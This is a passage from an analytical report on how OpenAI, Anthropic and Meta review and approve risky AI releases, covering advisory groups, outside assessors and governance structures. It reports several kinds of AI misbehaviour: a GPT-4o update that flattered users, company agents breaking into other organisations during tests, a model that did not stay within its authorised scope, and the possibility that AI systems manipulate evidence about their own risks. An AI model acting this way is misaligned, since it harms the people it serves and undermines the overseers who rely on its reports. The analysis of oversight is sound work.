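Much less is known about the SAG. OpenAI calls it a cross-functional group of company leaders. In a February update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and ways to reduce risk. The company has not published a list of members, so outsiders cannot tell how many run products, how many do safety research, or whether any lost their place after a disagreement. All of them work for the company that built the model, so unlike the FDA's committees, the SAG has no majority of members free of company ties. However, its members may also have more to lose than anyone else if OpenAI releases something dangerous.

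OpenAI has also broken up its Preparedness team, whose staff supply the SAG's evidence, and folded it into other groups, according to a Financial Times report of 17 August relayed in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026). The breakup came during a restructuring ahead of a planned stock market listing, five months after the company hired the team's leader from Anthropic.

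That could matter more than a change in the SAG's own membership. A separate testing team can write an unwelcome report without first persuading a manager whose group also has a model to finish. However, testers who sit with developers may hear about problems sooner, and Vaughan's account of NASA suggests that specialists can grow used to a danger however their organisation is structured. It is too early to say which effect is stronger, but OpenAI made the change about two weeks before it rated Astra Critical, when the SAG needed clear evidence more than ever.

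### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. It is unclear whether the company has published the revised rules.

The rewrite is separate from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, before the break-in, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In that announcement, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The wording of such documents has begun to have legal consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislators increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements.

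OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory. When OpenAI accepts a risk under this framework, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this record. The record is a good defence against the slow drift that Vaughan described, provided that somebody later checks the conditions.

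OpenAI published some new practices in the autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices", so at least part of the new rules was unfinished.

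OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and the SSC oversees them. If OpenAI means "may" literally, SAG review has become optional, whereas under the 2025 framework the SAG reviewed every covered deployment. A less worrying explanation is that the post also covers research and internal use, where the SAG was never involved in every decision.

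Earlier reviews should help give decision-makers more options. Before the training run starts, changing the plan may waste very little work. By the week of a launch, training the model differently would mean discarding months of work, so a reviewer can realistically propose only a delay or extra safeguards.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

Ten days after OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users used. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

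In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed the problem to several training changes that had combined badly. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which people tend to give to answers they find agreeable. This weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI had four sources of evidence before the launch. The results of its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good. Its safety tests focused on other dangers, such as malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and did not specifically warn of flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it.

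OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people had unfavorable impressions of it. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who could not quantify his fear of a cold launch. Their unease was the only evidence that pointed to the real problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to numbers that measured something else. Those numbers were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used approval from other users as a reason to release it, so a model that flatters people would do well on both measures.

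The post-mortem presents the decision as a choice between launching and holding back. There were options in between, such as a longer trial with volunteers or a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. The trial was evidently feasible, since OpenAI said afterwards that it would add a trial phase for users who opt in. But the post-mortem does not mention anyone proposing either option before the launch. A drafter or chair may have narrowed the choice, or people in a hurry may not have thought of anything else. Haste is plausible because, as The Decoder noted, the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The Decoder also quoted the company's preparedness chief, Johannes Heidecke, as saying that automation had helped it strike "a good balance."

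The SAG seems to have had no part in the decision. The framework covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and flattery is not one of the tracked capabilities. OpenAI had also moved persuasion out of the framework in the April revision, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The harm from GPT-4o was spread thinly over a great many conversations, which made it different in kind from the harms the SAG had to consider. Better members or a braver chair would not have changed this, because the limit was in the SAG's terms of reference.

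OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a measurement and the user trials look good. OpenAI wrote this account and chose what to include, but it also admits that it overruled the people who were right, which makes the account more believable than most corporate explanations.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

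Astra was the kind of model the SAG was meant to review. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began releasing Astra, starting with a limited set of organisations.

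OpenAI has a policy of sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. It did this with Astra several weeks before the release, while it still had time to change its plans. This early caution counts in the company's favour, because a review body that wanted an easy launch could have waited for proof.

Everyone inside the company already knew about the rating by the time it was made, two days before the release, so the short gap is less alarming than it looks. The important question is what standard the safeguards had to meet. The 2025 framework set out security controls and examples of safeguards for High models only. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote that it would stop development until it had specified a standard, and that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. So if OpenAI followed its own rules, it must have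 set a Critical standard after April 2025, possibly in the last few weeks before the launch.

Whoever drafted the Critical standard had more influence than anyone who later applied it. A committee that checks whether Astra's safeguards meet that standard is answering a fairly technical question. The company that wanted to release the model had already decided for itself how much protection such a model needs.

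According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and reporting by Axios, the company limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Both measures come from the framework's list of safeguards. A model can refuse dangerous requests reliably enough that criminals get nothing useful from it, or the company can give access only to people it trusts. Astra's release combined the two, so leadership had an option between full release and no release, and chose it.

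OpenAI could have spent a few months limiting Astra to people who defend computer networks, or waited until it had finished its new rules. There is apparently no public account of whether anyone in the SAG suggested either option, what the group's paper recommended, or what the SSC saw before the release. OpenAI has published the conclusion and safeguards that the decision-maker approved, but not a list of the other options available. Without that list, nobody can say whether the SAG narrowed the choice.

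### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the new model would not be released to the public in October as planned. In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's reviews do more than approve what the company already wants. Rivals were releasing new models that same month, so waiting put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The rules would also have made it fairly easy to argue for release. Under the framework, one or more kinds of evidence can be enough to address the danger that a model acts on its own, including evidence that the model follows instructions, that monitoring would catch it if it did not, or that it lacks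 the permissions to do harm. GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble with the first, but a drafter looking for the least disruptive solution could have proposed releasing it with tighter monitoring or fewer permissions.

Somebody decided that this was not good enough, possibly the SAG, the SSC or Altman. How much credit the review system deserves depends on who it was. If the SAG recommended holding the model and Altman agreed, the group can deliver bad news despite who appoints it. If Altman acted on his own, the decision was cautious, but we learn little from it about the advice.

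Caution also suited OpenAI's interests more than it normally would, because the problem with the model closely resembled what had gone wrong in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. A repeat by a publicly available model would have been a disaster for OpenAI as well as for its victims. NASA's safety staff were likewise firmer after the Columbia accident than before it. A similar fault found a few years after the last accident would be a harder test.

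Even so, the decision shows that the SAG's position under the chief executive does not always lead to a release. Reviewers may still stop a model with an obvious and embarrassing fault but set lenient conditions for models with less obvious ones, and the cancelled release cannot be used to test this weaker claim.

Courts may eventually supply better evidence, as they did with Kolter's testimony. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state alleges that the July attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal papers, which might include what the SAG wrote.

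### The embedded assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after its rival Anthropic had made a similar commitment. On 16 November the company named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each of them agreed to:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
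|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal models |
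| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI strongly influenced the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company had already published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is normal when researchers find a security flaw, since early publication would help attackers. It is less clearly justified when the finding is that a company's tests are poor.

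Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come largely from the assessors' announcements.

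The control over interviews is the most serious limit. An assessor who meets only approved employees could miss the people with doubts, as Linda Ham did when she asked about photographs of Columbia. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where a tester's unease might appear long before it reached a report.

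OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a procedure for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The reply is reasonable as a description of a trial, but it does not explain why assessors have so much less access than employees when employee-level access was promised.

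Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This gives readers a hint that something is missing, which SAGE's minutes and the final Vietnam paper did not.

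Some of the harshest critics used to work on safety at OpenAI. The company fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October, reportedly over how they shared information with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the July attack, and Wang had co-led the programme that prepares safety cases. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

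After their dismissal the three wrote to the SSC, the SAG and a third advisory body. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*|

In their open letter, the three dismissed employees describe former colleagues as afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a month earlier. Before that, they write, staff could disagree openly, and 394 employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development. The three have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss them. Whoever was right, the dismissals could make their colleagues more careful about what they tell an outsider or write in a report to the SAG. An assessor would then find no record of the options or warnings they left out.

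The assessors will mostly study models, training and tests. As thezvi points out, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that would include how leadership treats the SAG's advice. The closest to this is a second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how test results inform release decisions.

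## Anthropic's Risk Reports and the people who approve them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no equivalent of OpenAI's SAG in its safety rules. Its staff write a Risk Report, and two people approve it: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. Anthropic then publishes the report with some passages removed. This is an unusually open record compared with what the Vietnam working group wrote in November 1964, which the public could read only after a leak more than six years later. A Risk Report explains why the company thinks its decisions are acceptable, but it does not have to describe what else the company could have done.

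### Capability Reports

Anthropic (2026) describes its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards. From October 2024, staff collected the evidence about a model in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the RSO read it and decided whether the model had reached a threshold. If they chose to release the model, they were supposed to first show the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body that helps choose the board.

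Whether a model reached the threshold mattered a great deal, because the company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This gave people drafting a Capability Report some reason to find that a model fell slightly short, just as a manager facing a 12-week hold may accept a launch with no further testing.

There is a little evidence on how Anthropic handled close calls. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It covered much of this anyway in a published report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, while maintaining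 that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its tests for biological weapons risk were also inconclusive, and there it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed.

### The pledge that version 3.0 dropped

Two weeks after that determination, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the entire industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Version 3.0 also drops the general promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards.

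Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when competitors have similar models and at least one of them lacks good protections.

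Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. And one company might be unable to build some of the protections that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". The underlying argument was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

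The announcement mentions one alternative, defining the later safety levels so loosely that the company could easily comply. Anthropic thought this would betray the purpose of the policy, and it was probably right. The announcement does not discuss a milder change, such as keeping the pledge as the default and allowing exceptions that the board and the LTBT both approve. Such exceptions, similar to the one in OpenAI's framework, would have answered the argument about competition while leaving the burden of proof on whoever wanted to release a model.

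Critics doubt that Anthropic needs to stay at the front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) responds to the company's claim that it starts a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices. He considers those practices "still woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example they set does not make up for speeding up everybody else. He also uses Amodei's concession in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the race to the top still works to some extent, although less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. In that case, a company that paused would lose only some of its influence.

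This weakens Anthropic's argument but does not refute it, because nobody knows how much influence a company in second or third place would have. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful companies stop and careless ones do not, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge before it had become too damaging to keep. That is more honest than breaking it later, but it means nobody found out whether the company would have kept it.

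The change affects which options reach decision-makers because it altered the default. Under the old policy, a model had to wait unless someone could show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the new one, somebody has to propose waiting and defend it. After readers asked about this, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Its leaders therefore know that they can pause, but nobody has the job of proposing it to them.

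### From draft to signature

Under version 3.4, a Risk Report goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and drafting | Staff experts | Test results and other evidence |
| Feedback | Other employees, usually some outsiders | The report |
| Approval | The chief executive and the RSO | The report and the feedback |
| Notification | The board and the LTBT | The decision, the report and the internal feedback |
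| Publication | The public | A version with redactions |

The board and the LTBT normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. The policy calls for the two executives to share it "promptly", whereas the earlier policy had them share it before a release went ahead. The LTBT also gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so it may know about a difficult decision in advance, but its members ordinarily cannot reject it.

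The best feature of the procedure is how it handles feedback. Employees look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and their comments go with the report to the two executives who decide, and then to the board and the LTBT. This comes closer to recorded dissent than anything in OpenAI's framework, and Thiokol's engineers had no such channel. Much still depends on details that Anthropic leaves open, such as who chooses the commenters and whether the executives see the comments in full or only a summary.

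The drafters have considerable influence because the same experts assess the risk and write the report. No committee sits between them and the executives, so no chair can steer the discussion or draw out what a junior employee knows. Anthropic also foresees that once AI systems can do most of a research team's work, they may carry out much of the analysis behind assessments of their own risks. It recommends that developers then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

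The board and the LTBT must both approve the report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Suppose the experts think a model is moderately dangerous. If the drafter argues mainly that Anthropic's safeguards make the danger acceptable, the report needs two signatures, but if the drafter argues mainly that competitors already sell something just as dangerous, it also needs approval from the board and the LTBT. The same evidence could support either argument, so the drafter can affect who decides by choosing which one to emphasize.

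The RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who sign may also decide whether anyone else must approve. Some protections guard against abuse. Anthropic commits to saying openly when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Employees can complain about the RSO through a channel that reaches a board member. At least 200 employees receive the full report and can object if its reasoning looks contrived. Until July, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to it, but most of them now get a version with minimal redactions.

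Anthropic does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. Taken literally, the requirement that both approve means the RSO could stop a release, which would be more power than the SAG has at OpenAI. In practice, the RSO works at a company that the chief executive runs. The first two RSOs, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were also co-founders. Co-founders are hard to intimidate, but they also have about as much to lose from a delay as the chief executive does.

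A Risk Report must cover the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It need not compare the chosen course with a slower release, a smaller one or none, which is the largest gap for this subject. Officials who follow the British Treasury's guidance must at least show what would happen if they did nothing new. A reader of a Risk Report can tell whether the chosen course seems tolerable, but not whether a safer one was available with few added drawbacks.

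Anthropic also publishes the reports every three to six months, rather than with each model. If it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The next Risk Report then discusses whether the decision to start using the model still looks reasonable. This review may catch the slow drift that Vaughan described at NASA, but it comes too late to add an option to the original decision.

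### Outside reviewers

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the public version both omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions and covers a "highly capable" model. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can each declare that the first condition holds, so the executives cannot avoid a review by denying it. The company itself decides whether a model is "highly capable", and the bar is high.

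Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year through more hardware and better methods, it would instead grow about 81-fold.

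In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the test is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. If other sources of progress disappeared and AI exactly made up for the loss, the test would not be met, however much the company's research had come to depend on its models. The reasoning is that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense for a definition of runaway progress but less sense as a trigger for outside review, because the company could rely on its models for most of its research before it had to let an outsider examine the report.

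A change on 29 April 2026 partly closed this gap. The LTBT can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, however capable the models are. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, but the LTBT must approve them, which could stop the company from choosing lenient ones. However, the LTBT can ask for a private review, so the public may not learn what the reviewers found.

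Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. Between them they must see every section of the report, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights. They judge the evidence and reasoning and report their disagreements. They also recommend further ways to reduce the risk, which lets an outsider add an option that the drafters left out. Confidentiality limits what reviewers can publish, but they are free to criticise both the report and the company's conduct. The assessors at OpenAI work under tighter restrictions.

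The timing of the outside review is less good. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. They may finish as much as 37 days after the board and the LTBT first see the report, and the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved it by then. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's, which would help when the board and the LTBT have to approve. Getting the comments to the two executives before they sign would help in every case.

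METR, one of the organisations that now assess OpenAI, tried out this sort of review in 2025 on a pilot report about whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, but it did not accept all of the company's arguments. An executive who reads only about the agreement may let the weaker arguments stand, and the drafters may reuse them for a more capable model, for which the conclusion could be wrong. METR was also judging the size of the risk, not whether another course of action would have reduced it.

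About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Because the third party reviews procedure rather than results, it could find that employees never got to comment on a report, but not that executives ignored good comments. None of OpenAI's four assessors has a comparable assignment.

### The trust and the share prospectus

The LTBT is the least self-commissioned body in any of the company cases. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that it has five members, none of whom owns Anthropic stock. The trustees choose new members, and Anthropic announced that they had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*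 that the trust looks to him like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees depend heavily on the Risk Report and outside reviewers to tell them when something is wrong, which makes their new power to request a review more important.

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the law required it to describe its governance to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the LTBT as a body that helps ensure the company balances its goals responsibly. The LTBT's authority comes from a special class of shares, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the LTBT cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. If it objected to a release that Amodei and the RSO had approved, it would normally have to work through the board.

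It is uncertain whether the LTBT could win a board vote. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the board has seven seats, of which the LTBT fills three directly and shareholders fill another three. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes for those seats. The LTBT also nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders are expected to control the committee. The LTBT can therefore be sure of only three votes and needs the seventh director's vote to win.

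Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the company, told The Irish Times that such changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. Mowshowitz goes further and reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. By contrast, Kingston, who teaches business ethics, quotes Anthropic's statement of April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. As far as is publicly known, those directors have not yet had to vote against the founders on a safety decision.

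The LTBT's powers over Risk Reports come from the RSP, which is voluntary. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the LTBT. The board could therefore remove the LTBT's power to request reviews even if the trustees objected, although a board with four directors nominated by the LTBT would probably be reluctant to do so.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan, an LTBT appointee, runs a company that has to prove to a regulator that its products are safe, so he may be good at spotting weak safety arguments. But the RSP gives the committee no role in approving Risk Reports.

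### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later extended this programme, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

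The RSP did not require the restriction. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, although OpenAI's framework does. Anthropic chose the restriction, which suggests that somebody gave the decision-makers an option that the company's rules would not have produced.

Anthropic had at least three other options: release the model to everyone, release a version that refuses hacking requests, or keep it inside the company. It evidently considered the first, since it announced that it was not making the model generally available. The company also published a long account of the model's abilities and risks, but apparently nothing that compares the restricted release with the other two options. Keeping the model in-house would have avoided the risk of theft or misuse by a participant but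 left the flaws in other people's software unrepaired, so a cautious reviewer could have argued for either that or the restricted release.

It is also unclear who made the decision. The RSO approves relevant deployment decisions under the policy, so he presumably agreed to this one, and Amodei must have agreed too. What the board and the LTBT knew beforehand is not public. It is also unclear how much the decision hurt the company. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. If Anthropic had sold a hacking tool to the public and criminals had used it, the company would have suffered badly, so caution may also have served its commercial interests.

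### The delay announced on 30 November

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry had to improve the capabilities of AI models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own. Anthropic did slow down on its own five weeks after the filing.

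Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei denied that a particular incident or concern had led to the decision, although in July the company had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during tests. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the start of training had moved from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

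The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

More is public about the alternatives here than for Mythos Preview, because Amodei discussed some of them in his essay. He rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he left open a longer delay. He also proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the initial period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is less than a quarter of that. One plausible reason is that a voluntary wait, unlike a law, would not slow its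 competitors. Still, its chief executive evidently thinks 60 days is a sensible minimum for the industry, and it would be useful to know whether anyone at the company argued for adopting it at once.

Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and he announced it only eleven days after the shares began trading. Neither of the RSP's promises to delay seems to have applied, since Anthropic did not claim a clear lead or say that its competitors were well protected. So the company was more cautious than its policy required, as it had been in April.

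That is evidence about Amodei's judgement more than about the review process. Public accounts present the decision as his and the company's, and do not mention a Risk Report, the RSO, the board or the LTBT. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the case cannot show whether his advisers would have offered him a delay he did not want. A different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from shareholders, might need someone else to propose a delay. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so they would not bind a successor.

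It is also unclear when the company decided. Training had been due to start in November and the announcement came on November 30, so the company had probably decided some weeks earlier. If the board and the LTBT heard of the decision early, they could have asked for a longer delay or stricter conditions.

Those conditions are the most important information missing from the record. Amodei said Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training begins, but the news reports do not describe the new standards or name the person who will decide whether the company has met them. Without that information, readers could not tell whether a start in January meant that the company had met the standards or just that six weeks had passed.

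## Meta's chatbot rules for minors

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has had little control over what outsiders know about its internal reviews. A reporter obtained its chatbot rules in 2025, and the state of New Mexico obtained staff emails through a lawsuit. These documents mostly concern AI companions (chatbots that play a character and talk to the user as a friend or romantic partner) and whether people under 18 should be able to use them for romance. They show employees arguing for particular restrictions. No public documents show this for OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

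### The content standards

Meta's rules, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to an August 2025 Reuters investigation, republished in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children that they were attractive. One example involved an eight-year-old. The rules did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

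According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. When Reuters asked about the document, Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said the company already banned content that sexualised children, but admitted that it had enforced the ban inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

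In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Horwitz, the reporter who had obtained the document. Horwitz said Meta's position was that senior policy staff had never really meant to authorise such conversations. He pointed out that the company was using the document to train its models, so it was more than a draft of possible guidelines.

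If Meta's explanation is right, several departments approved a rule that their own leaders would have rejected. That could happen with a document this long, because people approve it as a whole and can miss one example. But the example about the eight-year-old came with a written explanation of why the answer was acceptable, so at least one person had thought about it.

The categories may have made approval easier. The document said that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". As Horwitz understood it, "acceptable" meant that Meta would not adjust the model because of such an answer. A lawyer who would have objected to a plan for romantic chatbots for children might have approved the same behavior as an output the company could tolerate.

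### What the safety staff asked for

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In January 2026, a week before the trial, his office filed internal messages from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its AI companions. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by" its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and refused to set reasonable limits. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) republished Reuters' report on the filing, but its headline wrongly attributes the state's allegation to a court.

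The messages support part of the allegation. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. The following month an employee reported that Zuckerberg, like them, wanted to block such characters, as well as explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers.

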